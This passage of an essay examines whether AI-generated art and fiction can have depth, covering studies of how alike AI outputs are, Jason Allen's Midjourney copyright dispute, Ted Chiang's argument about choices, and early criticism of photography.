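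To check whether it detects depth, the test should include human works that critics have long admired and others that they consider poor, all unfamiliar to the participants. If the third ratings can't separate these two groups, the test doesn't detect depth and its results for the AI works would mean little. Ratings after a single reading might well fail this check, since Porter and Machery's readers on average rated ChatGPT-3.5's poems above those of famous poets. Even a good version of the test could not measure a work's influence on later writers, or whether people still value it decades later.

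Defenders of AI writing can reply that hardly anyone judges human work by rereading it. An editor may give a story five minutes, a prize juror has a stack of novels to read, and most people read a thriller once. The $75 imitations written by people might not have improved on a third reading either. This is a fair objection to anyone who demands depth only from machines. A single reading is also close to the right test of whether AI can replace ordinary commercial fiction, because buyers usually read it once.

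It is less convincing as a defence of AI's best work, because the claim about depth compares that work with the human books people reread. So far researchers have mostly tested whatever a model produced, with little selection, while the human poems in Porter and Machery's study were by poets critics had already singled out. In a fair contest, a skilled person would generate hundreds of drafts, choose one and revise it. If the result did badly on a first reading, that alone should not count against it, just as a poor first reading did not count against Donne's sonnet.

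## Experiments on whether AI output grows alike

If 100 parents each ask a chatbot for a bedtime story, they may all like their stories, but an anthology of all 100 could be tedious after the first ten. Blind ratings of single works can't detect this similarity, so some researchers have collected many outputs and compared them.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer to get no AI help, the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Of the writers offered ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had used AI.

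Readers rated stories 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness when the writer could get one idea from AI. When writers could get up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. "Usefulness" here means how well a story suits its audience and how likely it is to become a publishable book. Readers also found the stories by writers with up to five ideas better written and more enjoyable, but no funnier. Writers rated their own stories about the same with or without AI.

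Less imaginative writers gained the most. Before writing, everyone took a short test that asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. Among low scorers, the option of five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of the best scorers, whose own stories hardly changed.

Doshi and Hauser then measured how alike the stories were. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories by writers with AI ideas were 0.7 to 0.9 points more similar to their group's average than unaided stories were to theirs. The scores of the unaided stories covered a range of 8.1 points, so the effect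 looks small, though this is a rough comparison because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

The stories written with AI ideas were probably more alike because writers stayed close to the idea they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's ideas than unaided stories were. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the public gets a narrower range of stories. The stories were eight sentences long, which left little room to depart from a starting idea, so the effect on a novel could be different.

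### Similar answers from different models

People wrote the stories in that experiment, but the similarity is much greater when models do all the writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They analysed 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

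Two models from Alibaba gave a self-help page the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same request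 therefore accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

The best-known example also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues reported that models' metaphors about time formed two visible groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer's group labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% contained a river and only 3% referred to weaving. In a second set from 15 mostly newer models, 81% contained a river. The answers were at least as concentrated as the original description implied, but mostly around rivers.

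Neither study shows that people would do better. Time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors, and many people would give it too if asked for one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and jobs such as keeper and clockmaker, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51%. Anthropic's model gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

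The name Elias occurred about 2,400 times per million words in these stories and 2.7 times per million in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. Amateur stories on Reddit used the 11 words about as rarely as the novels did. The comparison is a little unfair because novelists don't all start from the same three-word instruction, but it seems very unlikely that half of 20,000 people given that instruction would put a lighthouse in their stories.

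These characters have spread beyond chatbots. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that a character of that name, variously a lighthouse keeper, a clockmaker or a librarian, appears in self-published books on Amazon, on YouTube and on fake news sites. The software engineer Daniel May found that people hardly searched Google for the name before late 2025. Readers may find their first Elias Thorne story charming, but they couldn't tell from it how many others there are.

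### Pictures described and redrawn

Image models also tend to produce lighthouses. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Patterns, 2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected an image generator to a program that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a text, the program described it, the generator drew a new picture from the description, and so on for 100 rounds. The researchers ran 100 texts, chosen to be very different, at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, for 700 runs in all.

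The original subject usually disappeared within a few rounds. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. By the end, the runs had settled on about 12 kinds of scene, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palace interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures did not prevent it, and neither did using other models, which they tested in 16 combinations with 40 runs each.

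The number 12 comes from a method that puts every result into some group, however loosely it fits, so the number alone doesn't show how alike the pictures were. The pictures probably converge because a short description leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is common in its training images. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* quotes Hintze, who attributes the convergence largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes switched suddenly to another stock scene.

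People drift in a similar way. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, each person retold a story or redrew a picture from memory for the next person, and the content moved towards what people expected. Hintze's group did not put people through the same 100 rounds, so their results don't show how much worse the machines are. The experiment also leaves out the artist, who would normally reject repetitive images, so it resembles an automated content farm more than an illustrator using AI.

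### Why models converge

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. It learns these probabilities from a huge collection of mostly human writing. Picking likely words produces likely sentences, and a request without details doesn't steer the model away from them.

Companies then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that ratings narrow the range of the model's output because people prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. These were ordinary chatbot answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about stories.

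If several answers are equally good, their model predicts the following effect:

new share of an answer = *p*^γ / (the sum of *p*^γ over all the answers), with γ = 1 + α/β

*p* is the answer's share before training, α is how strongly raters favour familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1, which raises large shares and lowers small ones. Sampling at temperature *T* works in the same way, since it raises each share to the power 1/*T*. The table shows both effects on five invented metaphors for time.

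| Metaphor | Before ratings | After ratings (γ = 2) | After ratings, at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| Thief | 25% | 23.5% | 12.9% |
| Weaver | 15% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Glacier | 12% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Baker | 8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Different metaphors expected in ten answers | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

In this example, the river is no better than the baker, and a user who asks once and gets the river may be happy with it. The loss of variety appears only across many answers. A temperature of 2 would exactly undo the effect of the ratings here. But real models apply temperature to each word, not to whole answers, so a high setting also makes wrong words more likely and the text soon stops making sense.

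A preference for the familiar can't be the whole explanation, because Elias is a rare name in human writing. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all of that data. Of the 78,958 stories in its later training, only 3.8% contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3% in the example answers to 11% in the last stage of training. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that training steers models away from such material. That would give the harmless lighthouse stories influence far out of proportion to their number.

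Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through the same stages. They had each version write 16 stories per prompt and calculated how many clearly different stories the 16 amounted to. The figure fell from 6.9 before the later training to about 2.6 after it. Yet an AI judge preferred the fully trained model's stories to the earlier version's in more than 97% of comparisons. AI judges tend to favour polished AI prose, but this is still the clearest measurement of how individual stories can improve while the collection becomes less varied.

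The source of the example answers also mattered. One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other AI models and lost 62% of its variety at that stage, averaged over 15 kinds of task. A version that then trained on answers from a wider range of sources regained some variety but lost most of that gain at the next stage. Companies that train on each other's outputs may thus pass on the same habits, which would help explain why rival models write similar advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest this but could not check it, because most companies keep their training data secret.

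The extreme case is model collapse, in which developers train each new model on the previous model's output. If 1% of a model's metaphors involve a baker, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a successor that learned only from that sample would never use one. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that rare material disappears this way over successive generations. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and others showed the same year that this result depends on discarding the human data. Their models did not collapse when they added each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing it. The web is closer to this case, because old human pages remain available. But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee variety, since rare human examples still become a smaller share of the training data.

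### Is the sameness built in?

Most of the sameness in Olmo 3's stories seems to come from its later training, since the model produced far more varied stories before it. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions that went straight to the final kind of training, without the example answers or the ratings. These kept nearly all the variety, but the AI judge rated their stories no higher than those the model wrote before any later training. Variety is therefore easy to restore if quality doesn't matter, and the useful methods try to keep both.

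The simplest way to get more varied output is to change the prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers and the probability of each. In their tests, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two-thirds of the variety that a model had before its later training. Larger models gained more. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed a difference.

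| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several at once | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several at once, with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once, because a model that has just told a joke rarely repeats it in the same list. Asking for probabilities as well helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for every answer at once, or worse.

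Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, such as asking for a metaphor without clichés or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more spread out by the embedding measure. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the best wordings. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and more of the answers had no clear idea. A company could add such wording to its chatbot so that users wouldn't have to, but nobody checked whether the metaphors were any good.

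Changing the sampling alone has achieved less. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which drops very unlikely words so that the model can run at a high temperature without becoming incoherent, but most answers stayed similar. They concluded that companies should also change how they train models. Schaeffer's group replied that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about the others, especially since human evaluations of min-p had not shown that it adds variety.

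Models are also bad at choosing at random. In one example from a test prompt in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model picked the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 attempts. A separate program can avoid this by choosing at random from a list the model wrote. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) instead uses a random string of characters to guide the model's choice.

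Other researchers change the training, for example by rewarding answers that are both good and unusual. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special markers that each call up a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets people control the variety on request, and it preserved a wider range of solutions in mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers to those tasks, so a developer can reward unusual solutions without rewarding bad ones, whereas fiction can't be checked this way. Fine-tuning on a single author removed many clichés in the imitation contest, but if everyone used such a model to imitate the same novelist, their writing would be alike in a different way.

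### Sameness in human genres

Commercial fiction is also repetitive. Romances end happily, detectives solve the murder, and many readers buy the next book because it resembles the last. The human-written bestsellers on Amazon shared nearly as many rare phrases with other books as the AI ones did. Anyone who condemns AI stories for following a formula must also condemn much of popular human fiction.

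The repetition in AI stories goes further than genre requires, though, since no genre needs a character named Elias. The 2,700 novels in Hamilton and Mimno's comparison came from 12 genres, and averaging over them could hide names that are common in one genre. But even if every Elias in those novels belonged to a single genre with a twelfth of the words, the name would appear there about 32 times per million words, 75 times less often than in the AI stories.

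Human repetition is also more limited. An editor who receives three lighthouse novels in a month can turn down the third, and a novelist's favourite name appears only in that novelist's books. A chatbot answers each user separately, and a habit in one popular model reaches everyone who uses it. Artists can also move away from what has become common. Some Pixiv illustrators shifted slightly when AI pictures crowded their usual subjects.

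## How many choices a prompted work contains

In most of the experiments on sameness, researchers gave a model a short request and kept whatever it produced. Some people spend weeks with the same programs and throw away nearly everything, so their results may depend less on a program's tendencies. The best-known example is Jason Allen, who made the picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney. It won first prize in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and Allen has been trying since then to be legally recognized as its author.

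The picture is also a good test of an argument by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He thinks that art comes from making a great many choices, and that someone who writes a prompt makes too few.

### How Allen made the picture

The picture shows figures in long gowns in an ornate hall, with a city and a bright sky beyond. Allen told the U.S. Copyright Office that his prompt began with a description of the overall subject and a second description for Midjourney to combine with it, according to the Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023). He then added terms for the genre, tone, realism, colours, composition and period, and wording that he had found made pictures "pop".

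Allen revised and entered his prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four pictures. He picked one, had Midjourney make four variations on it, and accepted one of those. In Photoshop he removed a crack in the floor, a misshapen tower and dark marks on the city and the sky, partly with a tool that fills gaps automatically. He then enlarged the picture with another program, Gigapixel AI.

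Allen says in his lawsuit that he spent more than 110 hours on the prompts, according to BluPrint, or about ten and a half minutes on each of the 624. He also says he noted how each word affected the result and what changed when he moved it. But he refused to show the Office his prompts, saying this would be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody else can check how closely the picture follows his instructions.

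Allen entered the picture at the fair under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". Two of the judges said afterwards that they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

Allen did not mention AI when he applied to register the picture in September 2022, but the Office knew from news coverage of the prize that he had used it. An examiner asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the application that December. It also rejected both of his appeals, the second on 5 September 2023.

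US law gives copyright only to human authors, so the Copyright Office asked who had determined what the picture looks like. It concluded that Midjourney had, because a prompt influences the picture without dictating it. Midjourney starts from random visual noise and shapes it using patterns from its training images. The Office compared Allen to the plaintiff in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, a 2011 case about a wildflower garden. The court denied copyright because natural forces produce most of what a visitor sees in a garden, even though the gardener chooses and arranges the plants.

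Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024) reported that Allen sued in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked the judge to decide in his favour without a trial. The law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, a tool whose users can claim authorship.

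The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the plaintiff's prompts were ideas, which copyright does not protect. It compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one, which does not make the collector the painter. To show how little a prompt determines, it cites 12 pictures that Midjourney made from the words "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic owl, but its shape, shade and eye colour differ.

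The lawyers also argue that Allen's 624 prompts don't strengthen his claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn copyright. Nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and each time Allen could only accept or reject a whole picture.

Allen replies that artists have always been able to adopt accidents as their own. He cites a 1951 appeals court opinion suggesting that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may claim the altered copy. The government answers that the slip is still the copyist's own act, whereas Midjourney made the whole picture. Allen concedes that picking one shell at the beach may not make a person its owner. That comparison somewhat understates his role, though, because his prompts influenced the pictures, while a beachcomber has no influence on which shells wash up.

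The Office took the same view of prompts in general in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It concluded that, with the tools then widely available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author of the result, and it compared revising a prompt many times to re-rolling dice. People can still claim what they add themselves, such as edits or a drawing that remains visible in the output. The Office has registered thousands of works made partly with AI. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, it protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the Midjourney pictures. Allen could probably have registered his Photoshop work if he had given up his claim to the rest.

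The courts have not settled how much a person has to contribute to an AI-generated work to hold its copyright. Law360's page on *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no ruling by June 2026. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 2 March 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his program as the author in that case, while Allen names himself.

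*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a newer legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a stick-like cartoon creature that someone made with seven prompts and that became one of the best-known AI memes. On the Office's reasoning, ownership should not depend on whether a work took seven prompts or 624.

### Chiang's count

The number of choices matters to Chiang's argument. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in August 2024, he starts from the claim that art results from making a lot of choices. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains roughly 100. A model that turns that prompt into a 10,000-word story has to fill in for about 9,900 choices the person didn't make.

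Chiang thinks a model has two ways to make the choices that a prompt leaves out. It can average other writers' choices, which produces bland prose, or imitate one writer, which produces a derivative story. He concludes that neither produces interesting art.

The count is deliberately rough, and it can't measure depth directly. A haiku of 12 words contains only about 12 choices, and some haiku have rewarded readers for centuries. What seems to matter to Chiang is the proportion:

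concentration = choices the person made / choices the finished work contains

The haiku and the 10,000-word story both score 1, and the prompted story scores 0.01. This fits what Chiang said in an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. He called art "a concentrated form of intention" and said generative AI dilutes it by turning small inputs into big outputs.

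The weakest step in Chiang's argument is the one about averages. Language models don't have to write bland prose. Olmo 3, for example, wrote far more varied stories before its later training than after. A model could make the choices a prompt leaves open in ways that are stranger than an average, though not necessarily better. Chiang's description fits the chatbots that most people use better than it fits the technology as a whole.

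### Counting Allen's choices

By Chiang's rule, a final prompt of 100 words would give Allen 100 choices. If he also changed three words in each of the other 623 attempts, that would add 1,869 choices, for a total of nearly 2,000, or about a fifth of the choices in a 10,000-word story. The word counts are guesses, since the prompts are secret, but repeated prompting can raise the number of choices a great deal.

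Most of those choices left no direct mark on the picture, because each new prompt replaced the last. They may still have mattered, as a novelist's discarded drafts do. If Allen learned from 600 failures which words produced the light he wanted, his final prompt reflects all of them.

Allen also chose among the 2,496 pictures in his 624 grids, but these choices add less than one might expect. Picking one picture out of four takes two yes-or-no decisions, such as whether it is in the top row and whether it is on the left. Picking one out of *N* takes log₂ *N* such decisions.

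| How the person chooses | Yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|
| One picture from one grid of four | 2 |
| One picture from 624 separate grids (2,496 pictures) | about 11 |
| One picture from 5,000 | about 12 |
| One picture from each of 624 grids, each grid based on the last pick | 1,248 |

If every attempt starts afresh, doubling the number of pictures adds only one decision. If each grid develops the previous pick, every decision stays in the work, as a painter's earlier brushstrokes do. Allen describes this kind of development only near the end, when he asked for variations. Whether a tool preserves earlier decisions therefore matters more than the number of attempts, which agrees with the government's point about the 624th prompt.

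This calculation counts all decisions equally and so undervalues skill at selecting images. A person who recognises the one striking picture among 2,496 may be responding to a quality that nobody could have put into a prompt. Still, that person may never have considered most of the picture's thousands of details.

Several people have replied to Chiang that working with AI involves many choices. The photographer Phillip Toledano, quoted by the artist Tim Boucher on his blog, timboucher.ca, says he has to think more consciously than he does with a camera. He must decide on the people's faces, the weather, the viewpoint and the lens, some of which a photographer would find already in place. *Machina Lucida*, an essay in the art magazine *Spike*, argues that AI works often demand considerable effort from their makers and viewers.

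Chiang had already conceded part of this. His essay discusses the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL-E 2 to produce an exhibition of 20. Chiang also imagines an image generator that accepts tens of thousands of words over many sessions and gives its user very fine control, and he says such a user could deserve to be called an artist. He doubts that companies will build one, because most customers want a picture quickly.

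His count is therefore a good argument that most of what people now make with AI is worth only one look. It doesn't establish that nobody could make anything deep with a generative model, and the tools have developed in a way he thought unlikely. Since early 2025, image models have let people change part of a picture with an ordinary sentence and leave most of the rest unchanged. A person who gives 500 such instructions may keep nearly all 500 decisions in the finished picture. The government's lawyers say Allen's case does not concern these newer models.

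Chiang is more doubtful about prose. In the interview with Erickson, he compares an interface to the controls of a vehicle. A pilot needs more controls than a driver because a plane can move in more ways than a car. Similarly, an artist needs a tool, such as Photoshop, with as many controls as pictures have ways to differ. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he says that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he can't imagine a technology that gives more control over them than writing them does.

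This seems right for wording, because anyone who specified every sentence to a model would already have written the story. It is less convincing for plot and structure. A novelist might ask for ten versions of a chapter, each from a different character's viewpoint, and learn which one the book needs before writing the chapter.

### Works that rest on a few choices

Other critics accept that prompting involves few choices but deny that this matters. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, in a passage that Boucher reprints, points out that many admired artists gave up control on purpose. Dada artists dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at printing stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and shapes. John Cage and Samuel Beckett used chance to compose texts. Wong concludes that artists can make fewer decisions without losing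 vision or meaning.

Found objects show even more clearly that a work can have depth without thousands of choices. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp took a factory-made urinal, turned it on its back, signed it "R. Mutt" and submitted it to an exhibition in New York under the title *Fountain*. He made perhaps five choices. Critics and artists have argued about the work for more than a century, so it has rewarded attention.

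These examples support the case for prompted pictures less than they seem to. Duchamp's choices matter because of the questions they raise about art, and the urinal's curves are mostly irrelevant. Someone could raise such questions with AI pictures, for instance by exhibiting 1,000 generated lighthouses to make people notice how alike they are. But Allen offered his picture as something beautiful to look at, and most of what a viewer sees in it is detail that Midjourney supplied.

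Tossing a coin can also lead artists to choices they would never have made out of habit, because heads and tails are equally likely. A model, by contrast, tends to produce whatever its training made likely, such as a lighthouse, so it can strengthen the habits that Cage wanted to escape.

Chiang accepts chance as an aid. He told Erickson that the novelist Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Dick used the coins to decide events, but he still had to write the novel, and they didn't help him write faster. Chiang would accept generative AI in the same role, to prompt a writer to write.

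The neuroscientist Erik Hoel also questions the count, arguing in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either* that many human choices are nearly automatic. Chiang's essay, for example, opens by discussing a Roald Dahl story about a writing machine, a comparison many earlier articles on AI had made. Hoel guesses that the average essay is 99.9% unoriginal and that a good writer like Chiang might get this down to 90%. If a piece contains 10,000 choices, those guesses would leave ten original ones in the average piece and 1,000 in a good one.

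Hoel offers no measurements, but his argument implies that the number of unusual choices a person makes matters more than the total. A person who leaves the routine choices to a model might then lose little, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are routine. In fiction, an ordinary word in an odd place can be the best thing on the page, and a writer who never worked through the sentence might not have found it.

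Boucher objects that he is hardly aware of choosing when his writing or painting goes well. Chiang's count includes unconscious choices, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that "choice" may be the wrong word for much of what skilled people do. A pianist doesn't decide on each finger movement, but the movements still reflect years of practice that a prompt can't convey.

### Whether anyone means anything by it

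Chiang also has an argument that doesn't depend on counting choices. He writes that language is a system of communication and requires an intention to communicate. A dog or a small child can show that it is happy to see someone. ChatGPT can produce the words "I'm happy to see you", but it feels nothing and wants nothing, so in his view it isn't really using language. By this reasoning, a story from a model wouldn't be communication either.

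Hoel's reply does not answer this argument, which he largely agrees with. His 2022 essay "AI Art Isn't Art" made much the same case. Wong's examples of chance are a stronger objection, and found objects are stronger still. The factory that made Duchamp's urinal had no artistic intention, yet the work communicates something because a person chose and presented it. If that is enough, a person can mean something by a picture that a model made, just as people express sympathy with a printed card that someone else wrote.

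On this view, what matters is whether Allen's intention shaped the picture. He says he directed its tone, style and composition, but he did not claim to have specified the number of people, the dresses, the background or where the light comes from. Viewers may therefore be interpreting details that he accepted but meant nothing by.

In the interview, Chiang argues that viewers care about this by imagining a machine that makes an emotionally moving picture every time someone presses a button. He doubts that anyone could respond to each picture as they would to Picasso's *Guernica*, because they would know they could get another by pressing the button again. He concludes that the value of art depends partly on knowing how it was made.

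The example is persuasive about the machine's output as a whole, but less so about one picture that a person selected and showed to others. Factories could also make urinals in any quantity, yet *Fountain* still held people's interest. The studies of labels support Chiang to a degree, since people rate a text lower if they think AI wrote it, but the average effect is small.

One could also resist the argument by denying that meaning depends on the author's intention. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), the critics W.K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poem shouldn't be judged by what its author intended. Readers find things that writers never planned, and Chiang agrees that artists can't control interpretation. He mentions Jeff Bezos, who enjoys Iain Banks's openly socialist novels, apparently without noticing their politics.

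If meaning can come from the reader, a text without an author could have it too. But people who see a face in a cloud soon stop looking, because there is nothing more to find. They keep looking at a poem partly because they trust that someone arranged it with care.

The literary critic Henry Oliver goes further in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (Oliver, 2024). He disputes Chiang's claims about choice, effort and communication, and he thinks an AI can itself make different choices. A language model does select each word from many candidates, and newer models can draft a passage, find fault with it and try again. That answers Chiang's argument about the number of choices, because the model would have made the 9,900 that the prompter did not. It answers his argument about intention only if choosing for a reason is enough to mean something. Chiang thinks meaning something also requires feelings and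 desires, and people disagree about whether a machine could have them.

Oliver doesn't think the current results are good, and he had recently argued that AI was not writing good poetry. He thinks the reason is still something of a mystery, whereas Chiang thinks the technology itself rules out good work.

Damiani replies in *What Ted Chiang’s New Yorker Essay Gets Wrong About Art and AI* that a loose consensus decides what counts as art and that artists have worked with AI for years. This is a fair point about the word "art", but people can agree that a picture is art even if none of them wants to see it again.

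### Who made it, and whether it is any good

The Copyright Office and Chiang both deny that a person who types a short prompt is an author, but for different reasons. Chiang imagines a kiosk where a customer types an idea for a book. A librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang calls the customer a plagiarist, even if every book in the library is out of copyright. He is making a moral judgement about taking credit, which he keeps separate from the law. Once copyright in Ansel Adams's photographs expires, anyone may sell prints of them, but it will still be dishonest for anyone else to claim to have taken them.

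When Allen argued that a prize-winning picture must be original enough to register, the Office's lawyers replied that the Office doesn't consider artistic merit and had never called his picture insufficiently creative. They objected only that he was claiming material he hadn't made.

A work's copyright status therefore doesn't show whether it has depth. A dull holiday snapshot usually has copyright, while the wildflower garden in the Chicago case had none, though people might have visited it with pleasure for years. A ruling in Allen's case would decide whether, in law, he made most of the picture, but not whether it is worth a second look.

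The two questions also need different evidence. Allen's control over the picture would be fairly easy to test if he released his final prompt and Midjourney ran its 2022 version again. Researchers could generate 100 pictures with the full prompt and 100 with one instruction left out, then calculate

control over a feature = share of pictures with the feature when the prompt asks for it − share when it does not

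If 90% of the pictures had a golden sky when he asked for one and 70% had one when he didn't, his words would account for only 20 percentage points. If the second figure were 5%, his words would account for 85 points. A feature that rarely appeared in either set would be due more to chance and to his choice among the results.

Researchers wouldn't need the prompt to test the depth of Allen's picture. They could adapt the rereading test for stories by showing viewers the picture alongside equally unfamiliar paintings of similar subjects. The state fair prize can't replace such a test because it shows only that the judges preferred the picture to the other entries in its category that year.

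## How photography came to be accepted as art

Others besides Allen have compared an image generator to a camera. The comparison supports a broader defence of AI art, the view that depth belongs to particular works and that no medium guarantees it or rules it out. The usual precedent is photography, which critics once said could not be art because a machine made the picture. Museums now hang photographs beside paintings.

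### The early critics

In 1857 the English critic Elizabeth Eastlake made one of the fullest early cases against photography as art. She knew photography well. Her husband was the first president of the Royal Photographic Society, and she had often posed for the pioneering Edinburgh photographers David Octavius Hill and Robert Adamson, according to the biographical note *Lady Elizabeth Eastlake* (2003). In *Photography*, she argued that art depends on "the power of selection and rejection", which a machine lacks. She said a painter takes most care over the most important part of a picture, but the camera rendered every button on a dress perfectly and spoiled the face.

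Many of her complaints were technical. The plates of the day made blue things look pale and yellow things look dark, and an exposure long enough to capture the trees left the sky blank. Later film fixed these faults. Her point about selection didn't depend on chemistry, and it resembles Chiang's argument that a prompt contains too few choices.

Eastlake valued photography but thought its proper business was recording facts. She believed even a poor photograph had historical interest because it preserved details such as a child's shoes or the words on a playbill. The poet Charles Baudelaire was much harsher in his review of the Paris Salon of 1859. He called photography the refuge of painters too lazy or untalented to finish their studies, and wanted it to serve the arts and sciences the way shorthand and printing serve literature.

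The economic argument also resembled today's. Eastlake admitted that many painters of cheap miniature portraits had lost their work. She replied that for every ten of them, a hundred people now earned a living from photographic portraits, though her figures were impressions rather than counts. She said that studios also paid artists to colour the prints, and that the miniaturists could never have met the demand for portraits. Kommers and colleagues similarly say that human makers could not meet the demand that slop fills.

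### Oscar Wilde, No. 18

In 1884, American law accepted that some photographs have authors. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, had made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and a printing company had sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies of it without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it merely reproduces an object's features by mechanical means.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the $610 judgment for Sarony. The court relied on the choices he had made in posing Wilde, selecting and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, arranging the light and shade, and drawing out the expression he wanted. The justices declined to decide whether an "ordinary" photograph, made without such choices, deserved copyright.

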